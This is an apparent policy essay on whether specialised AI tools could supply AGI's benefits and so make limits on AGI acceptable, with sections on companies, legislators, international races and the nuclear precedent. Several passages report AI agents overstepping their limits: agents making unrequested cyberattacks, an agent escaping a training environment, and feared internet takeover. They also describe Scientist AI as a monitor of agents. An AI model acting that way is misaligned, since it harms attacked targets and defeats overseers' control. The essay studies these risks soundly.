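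The table also shows how tools weaken the case for haste, which Bostrom accepts. He imagines becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years, without AGI. A 50-year wait would then carry about the same risk of death as 5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5 years at today's rates. But he doubts that AI just short of AGI will bring such gains quickly, because new treatments must pass trials and then reach billions of people. Even if mortality fell to almost nothing, the pauses he considers best would lengthen only moderately unless people valued the distant future more than he usually assumes.

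In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom rejects the approach Bostrom takes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He objects that it leaves out future generations and people's real preferences, since most people would refuse even a small risk of extinction in return for a thousand years of life. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of humanity before they build superintelligence. In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom replies that he regards the approach as only one part of a fuller view.

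Delay has real downsides even for people who agree with Haggstrom, and it affects some people more than others. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have the least to lose from a gamble and the least time to wait.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Any limit on AGI has to separate permitted tools from forbidden systems, but useful tools tend to become more like the forbidden systems. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI confined to giving answers will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than AI that acts. Requiring a person to approve every step slows the system down. An agent can also choose which data to collect and which calculations to run, so it learns faster than a program that only receives what people give it.

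A program that predicts which molecules will stick to a protein improves faster if it can choose which molecules chemists test next, and faster still if it controls a robot that tests them overnight. It also needs a broad knowledge of biology to interpret surprising results. Each change has a good medical reason, but together they make the program closely resemble the AI scientists that ARIA describes.

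Commercial pressure works in the same direction. Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that companies find the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that engineers cannot keep an AI docile just by wanting to, because training it to be more effective also tends to make it more driven.

Not every AI tool becomes both general and autonomous. Waymo's cars drive themselves but have not become general. AlphaFold's later versions can also predict how proteins bind to DNA and drugs, but they do not act on their own. The pressure to make tools both general and autonomous is strongest in open-ended research, where each result changes what to do next. Many of the cures that advocates promise would have to come from such research.

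A law could require a person to approve each experiment, but approval would become a formality if the program proposed thousands a day. Keep The Future Human would allow people to combine several limited components into a highly capable general system, as long as humans can monitor and control the whole. Regulators would then have to judge the combined system, which is harder than checking the size or purpose of each part.

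### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio proposes building AI that is highly capable and knows about many subjects but has no goals. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop this "Scientist AI". LawZero aims to make a system as intelligent as possible while limiting its goals and its means of acting. Scientist AI is therefore closer to the general but passive "oracles" that Aguirre would permit than to a narrow tool like AlphaFold.

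Its core is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The predictor's training differs from a chatbot's in two ways. First, if a newspaper reports that a drug cures cancer, the training data record only that the newspaper said so, and the predictor must estimate whether the claim is true. This should teach it to explain what people say without adopting their aims. Second, developers never reward it for what happens after someone uses an answer, so training does not encourage it to flatter or manipulate people. Separate code handles any actions and withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would be too dangerous.

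*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in many separate answers that fit together. If that took ten independent errors, each with a one in ten chance, the probability of all ten would be one in ten billion. Real errors often have a common cause, so the argument depends on training not pushing them in the same dangerous direction.

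The proof does not cover several other dangers, including deliberate misuse and honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. They also acknowledge that people could build the predictor into an agent. A programmer could ask it which action is most likely to make a company richer, take that action, and repeat. A law that permitted Scientist AI would still have to control what people connected to it.

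In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the project, according to LawZero (2026). Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that the money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. But the largest AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so Scientist AI may struggle to keep up with their models. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 (Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*).

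Scientist AI's first job will be to monitor agents such as Anthropic's Claude and block actions that seem too dangerous. That role makes it a technical fix for the risks of general AI, and news of it could make a ban on AGI seem less necessary. LawZero also expects it to suggest hypotheses to researchers in medicine and other fields (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026). That would make it a substitute for some of the benefits expected from AGI, but advocates of restraint cannot yet point to a discovery it has made.

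## Would substitutes move AI companies, legislators and governments?

Company leaders, senior researchers, legislators and officials, rather than voters, decide when a company trains its next model. Many of them want AGI for reasons that have little to do with cures, so an AI tool that found cures would leave those reasons in place.

### Five reasons to build more capable AI

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says he is building AI because of its benefits to humanity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If tools short of AGI could do this almost as fast, he could pursue the same goal without AGI.

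Most leaders have several reasons for pursuing frontier development, which means building models more capable than any that exist. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman look at AI from commercial, national and human perspectives. The table separates the main motives.

| Motive | What a substitute would have to provide | Would AI tools provide it? |
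|---|---|---|
| Benefits to humanity | Cures, science and prosperity | Partly, and perhaps later |
| Profit | As much income as general AI | Probably not for the leading companies |
| Scientific ambition | Equally interesting problems and as much prestige | For some researchers |
| Military and economic rivalry | Comparable national power | Only in part |
| Fear that someone else will build AGI first | Assurance that nobody else will | No |

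Scientific ambition may be easier to redirect from AGI to narrow tools than it seems. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a narrow tool that predicts protein structures. But someone who wants to understand intelligence itself will not find such a tool a satisfying replacement.

Fear of a rival can keep people building AGI even if they think nobody should. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would be hard to stop because its upsides were "tremendous", the cost of building it was falling and the number of builders was rising. They thought stopping it would take something like a worldwide surveillance system, and that even this might fail. A good substitute would make the upsides of superintelligence less important, but the cost would still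 be falling and there would still be other builders.

Leaders also have an incentive to talk more about cures than about profit, so their public statements are better evidence of which arguments they consider respectable than of what would change their decisions.

### What AI tools would earn

Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he found it hard to imagine there not being "trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030". His company depends on investors, so he has reason to be optimistic. But investors who share his expectation will compare any tools offered as a substitute for AGI with that revenue.

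Medicine alone could not match that figure. Drug companies sell very roughly $1.7 trillion of medicines a year worldwide. Suppose that AI tools helped design a quarter of them, and that AI companies received a generous royalty of 10 per cent. They would earn

$1.7 trillion × 0.25 × 0.10 ≈ $43 billion a year.

The world's workers, by contrast, earn about $55 trillion a year. If AI companies could replace or assist workers in almost every occupation and collected 2 per cent of that sum, they would earn $1.1 trillion a year. This larger market depends on generality, one of the three properties that Aguirre wants governments to limit in combination. Driverless taxis, medical scanners and other specialised products would add to the $43 billion, but companies would have to develop each one separately.

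A freeze on new capabilities would hurt companies less, because they could keep selling their existing general models and would save the expense of training larger ones. But the leading companies would lose their lead if everyone had to stop at the same level. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The followers would therefore catch up within about a year, and customers could choose the cheapest model. DuPont, by contrast, expected a limit on CFCs to give it an advantage, because few competitors could make the replacements.

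A company that is losing the race has less reason to oppose a limit. In an invented example, each company would make $40 billion a year in profit under a limit on AGI. Without a limit, the first company to build AGI would make $500 billion and the others nothing. A company with a one in five chance of winning can expect 0.2 × $500 billion = $100 billion from the race, so it prefers to continue, while a company with a one in twenty chance can expect $25 billion and prefers the limit. The leaders may suspect that any rival that calls for restraint is just trying to catch up.

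Drug companies and makers of specialised AI could come to support restraint, much as makers of alternative refrigerants supported limits on HFCs. But they would need a reason to want limits on general models. A drug company that expects general models to improve its research would rather have both those and specialised AI.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposal

In late 2026, the leaders of two frontier companies accepted some restraint. Amodei's September essay called for slowing the development of more capable models because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

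Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two. He changed his position because AI had become more dangerous and researchers could make better use of the time, though he still expected the same benefits from building it.

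*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators inside the companies, and limits on speed. Anthropic had also postponed training its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement on the forum LessWrong.

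A six-week delay is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese companies, so it could matter in the race. It matters much less to patients, because if AI will cure most diseases in 5 to 10 years, six weeks lengthens their wait by only 1 to 2 per cent. Anthropic hardly needed a substitute to justify so small a loss, so its decision is weak evidence about a limit that would postpone cures for decades.

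The delay may also have been easier for Anthropic than it sounds. A commenter on the forum asked whether the company had just finished training some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another wrote that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work, which would be a larger sacrifice.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in an essay of 6 September that companies could not safely continue at full speed for much longer. According to Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, he wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory and be enforced by auditors, governments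 or international bodies.

Altman and Brockman's November post went further, proposing that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and loosen them as safety methods improve. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so a better model has a lower score. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not.

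Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. This is a change from 2023, when they argued that trying to stop it would be risky and difficult. But they did not cite other sources of its benefits as a reason humanity could do without it.

Their post does say that AI is "already accelerating scientific discovery" and helping people find treatments for diseases. An advocate of restraint could use this to argue that people would still get much of the promised benefit if AI development were limited. Altman and Brockman draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, likewise attributes scientific progress and economic growth to what "very intelligent machines enable".

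Amodei presents the benefits as a reason to keep building too. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Tools would weaken only the argument from benefits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the safety argument, saying that Amodei asserts without showing that careful work can make the danger very small. Persuading Amodei of this would probably affect Anthropic's plans more than a new drug from a narrow program would, because he has said the company would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

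Both companies therefore slowed down, or offered to, because of danger, and both considered their competitors. OpenAI said its pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Neither company cited benefits available without further AI progress as a reason to slow down.

Senior researchers may be easier to win over than the companies that employ them. Constantin counts a July appeal by 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other AI companies among the earlier calls the proposal builds on. A researcher who joined the field to cure diseases could move to work on specialised tools, whereas a chief executive would first have to persuade a board and investors.

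### How legislators respond to accounts of AI

The best experiment on legislators measured whether they would pay attention to AI at all. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*) emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. The emails came from a non-partisan AI think tank and invited legislators to an online seminar that December. Each legislator received one of six versions at random.

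Some versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered a fact sheet with neutral information about AI. A control version gave only basic information about the think tank. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, registered for the seminar, or attended it.

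Stories increased engagement by 30 per cent compared with the control email, and expert information did about as well. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in every 100 legislators had engaged with the control email, 13 would have engaged with a story. Emails about economic and geopolitical effects worked no better than those about social and ethical ones, whichever party the legislator belonged to. Legislators engaged much more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

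The experiment suggests that a true story about a patient who recovered with a drug designed by an AI tool might interest a legislator as much as a technical report would. It does not show that the story would persuade the legislator to vote for restraint, because clicking on a link carries no political risk and none of the emails offered a substitute for AGI or asked for a limit on it. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT was released, when few legislators had firm opinions about AI or had heard much from AI lobbyists.

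Congress may respond more to public discussion of AI's economic side than to moral concerns. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared 4.9 million of the public's tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. A rise in the public's tweets predicted a later rise in those from Congress for AI in general and for innovation and the economy, but not for ethics.

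This gives advocates of restraint a reason to discuss jobs and growth as well as danger. But members of Congress were not ignoring ethics, since they posted about it almost as often as about innovation (413 times against 417). They may have learned about it from experts or campaigners instead. Schiff also warns that his method cannot firmly establish causation, and posting about a subject on Twitter may not lead to legislation.

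Researchers have surveyed few legislators directly, and no survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked whether they would limit AGI more readily if other tools could supply its benefits. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey from late 2021 and early 2022. The researchers invited 7,355 state legislators and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Because under 2 per cent responded, the answers may come mainly from people with an unusual interest in AI.

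Jacobson and colleagues found broad support in both parties for early AI policy, even for some kinds of regulation. In Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, sponsors often got bills passed by placing them in a policy field where the parties were not already fighting, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". Agreement became harder as lobbying grew more organised and proposals moved from creating study groups to imposing obligations.

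Medicine looks like a promising field for offering substitutes for AGI, since legislators of both parties want cures. But if one committee handled funding for medical AI tools and another handled the limit on AGI, legislators could pass the popular funding and drop the limit. Putting both in one bill would avoid this problem, but might also draw medical AI into the dispute over regulation.

Some British legislators have supported strict limits after hearing mainly about danger. In December 2024, the campaign group ControlAI began briefing legislators on the risk of human extinction, and by May 2026, 125 had signed its statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 11 members of Parliament from three parties, including two signatories, sponsored an amendment that would require ministers to report on possible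 causes of AI emergencies, including superintelligence.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel has also introduced a bill, drawn up by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members rarely become law. ControlAI had no comparison group, and members who were already worried may have been more likely to accept a meeting. Still, its results suggest that legislators can be persuaded to sign without a promise of cures. Such a promise may matter more when a minister has to defend a law against objections from companies and patients.

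A statement in the House of Lords in January 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), mentioned better healthcare and climate action as opportunities from "advanced transformative AI", alongside the risks. Officials who think of these benefits as part of a package with advanced AI would need good evidence that tools can deliver them separately.

### Money in the American midterms

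AI companies and their leaders also spend money to influence who makes the laws. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports policies friendly to the AI industry. Brockman has been its biggest donor. He therefore paid for campaigns against tougher regulation in the same year that he co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits. He may see no contradiction, since a company can want common rules for superintelligence and oppose most other rules. But legislators will notice that he spent his money on opposing regulation.

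The spending seems to have achieved little in the November 2026 midterm elections. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. No published study appears to have separated the effect of promising cures and growth from that of the industry's other advertising, so the results do not show that voters rejected those promises. The results may still reassure legislators that they can support regulation and keep their seats.

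### Why tools alone would not end a race between countries

Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to build AGI or hold back. The table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome is for one of them, after allowing for the danger from AGI.

| Outcome | Without AI tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 2 | 6 |
| Both countries build AGI | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country builds AGI | 8 | 8 |
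| Only its rival builds AGI | 0 | 1 |

Without tools, neither country wants an agreement, because each gets 2 if both hold back and 3 if both race. Good tools raise the value of mutual restraint to 6, so both would prefer an agreement. But each would still gain by breaking it, because building AGI brings 8 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 3 instead of 1 if the rival builds it too.

Verification can remove this temptation. Let *q* be the chance that inspectors catch a country that cheats, and *F* the penalty it would suffer. The country keeps the agreement if

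8 − *qF* < 6,

which means that *qF* must be greater than 2. With a penalty of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all cheating. If better tools raised the value of mutual restraint from 6 to 7, *qF* would only have to exceed 1, and catching a little over a quarter would be enough. Tools therefore make an agreement more attractive to sign and somewhat easier to enforce, but they do not make inspections unnecessary.

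The most disputed number is the 8 for building AGI alone. If leaders believed that the first country to build AGI would lose control of it and everyone would die, they would see building it alone as far worse than holding back. They would not be tempted to cheat, with or without the tools. Evidence of danger could therefore change the race between countries more than a substitute could, if both governments believed it.

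Governments have so far concentrated on oversight. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. According to Amodei, it advocates steps similar to Anthropic's practice of giving outside evaluators almost the same access as employees. He considers such evaluators the key to checking whether companies keep their promises about pace. The accord could therefore provide some of the oversight needed for a limit on AGI, but it does not offer AI tools as a reason to accept one.

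Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use when it leads the G20 in 2027. A promise to share medical AI could fit under beneficial use and might attract countries without frontier AI companies. As Burnham described it, though, the compact would not require anyone to give up AGI in return.

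Chinese officials have talked about both shared benefits and danger. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and offered to share China's AI with other countries, especially developing ones. China has not made that offer conditional on restraint. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that rapid AI self-improvement could threaten human survival. The US and China have also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline could reduce misunderstandings, but inspectors would need much more information to verify that countries were keeping to a limit.

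### The nuclear bargain

Governments have once before offered a technology's civilian benefits in return for restraint. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries that have it promise to help them develop it. Five nuclear powers also promised to pursue disarmament. OpenAI's leaders drew partly on this model in 2023, when they compared superintelligence to nuclear energy and proposed an agency like the IAEA to oversee it, as AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* reports.

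Nearly every country has joined the treaty, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. But the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that the civilian nuclear help promised in the treaty undermines its goal of stopping the spread of weapons. He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor seemed to increase the risk.

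The physics makes this plausible. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the type of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Many power stations need about 4 per cent, and a bomb typically uses about 90 per cent. Most of the effort goes into removing the unwanted atoms at the start, so a country that has reached 4 per cent has already done about two-thirds of the work for a bomb. India took another route, making the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

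Other researchers dispute how much of the danger comes from civilian help. Matthew Kroenig, also a political scientist, found that the risk came from sensitive transfers, such as plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. A government that already wants a bomb may also seek civilian help as a cover, in which case the help did not create the ambition. Fuhrmann adjusts for threats and other differences between countries, but he cannot fully measure a government's secret intentions.

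Nicholas Miller gave a more hopeful reply in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepts that nuclear power gives a country skills useful for making weapons, but argues that it also attracts attention, so others are more likely to detect a weapons programme. The country also has more to lose from sanctions because it depends on foreign fuel and equipment. In the 1970s South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have separated plutonium after heavy pressure from the United States, which threatened to withhold civilian nuclear assistance, among other things.

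These findings suggest that what a country shares matters as much as whether it shares. Sending other governments large numbers of AI chips would resemble the transfers that worry Kroenig, because the recipients could use the chips to train AGI. Supplying medicines, or access to an AI tool that runs on the supplier's computers, would give away less capability. The supplier could also cut off the tool if the recipient broke the agreement, which is the kind of leverage Miller describes.

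The nuclear bargain is a better precedent for countries that are behind in AI than for the leaders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons while they negotiated disarmament. Countries that gave up the bomb lost no civilian benefits, since bombs don't generate electricity, but countries that gave up AGI might lose some cures for disease. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own weapons through separate agreements. Under a 1987 treaty they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each side's inspectors visited the other's bases. They did this without any civilian substitute, because each could see that the other was disarming.

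### Who might accept the offer, and on what terms

Governments without frontier AI companies are probably the most open to an offer of AI tools. Their countries would lose little profit by supporting a limit and have little chance of winning a race, and they could gain medicines they might otherwise have to buy from the winner. Canada and Germany are already paying for Bengio's work on a less dangerous kind of AI. These governments would want guaranteed access to the tools, just as developing countries wanted money and technology before they gave up CFCs. They cannot stop AGI by themselves, but some have companies that supply equipment the leading AI companies need. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips.

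Substitutes also have a good chance of moving legislators who worry about AGI but fear blame for delaying cures. These legislators would need examples of treatments that a specialised system had helped to produce, preferably vouched for by a scientist in the field. Researchers who want to cure diseases could accept specialised tools instead of AGI for their own work if the tools came with funding, data and computing power. Companies far behind in the race might welcome a limit, but only if it also bound the leaders.

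The leading companies and the governments of the United States and China are the hardest to persuade by offering tools, and their consent matters most. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for rules that apply to their competitors, and Amodei also wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. An offer to these leaders would have to start with limits that each side could verify the other was following. Tools could then make it easier for a president or chief executive to explain to patients, investors and voters why holding back does not mean giving up on cures.
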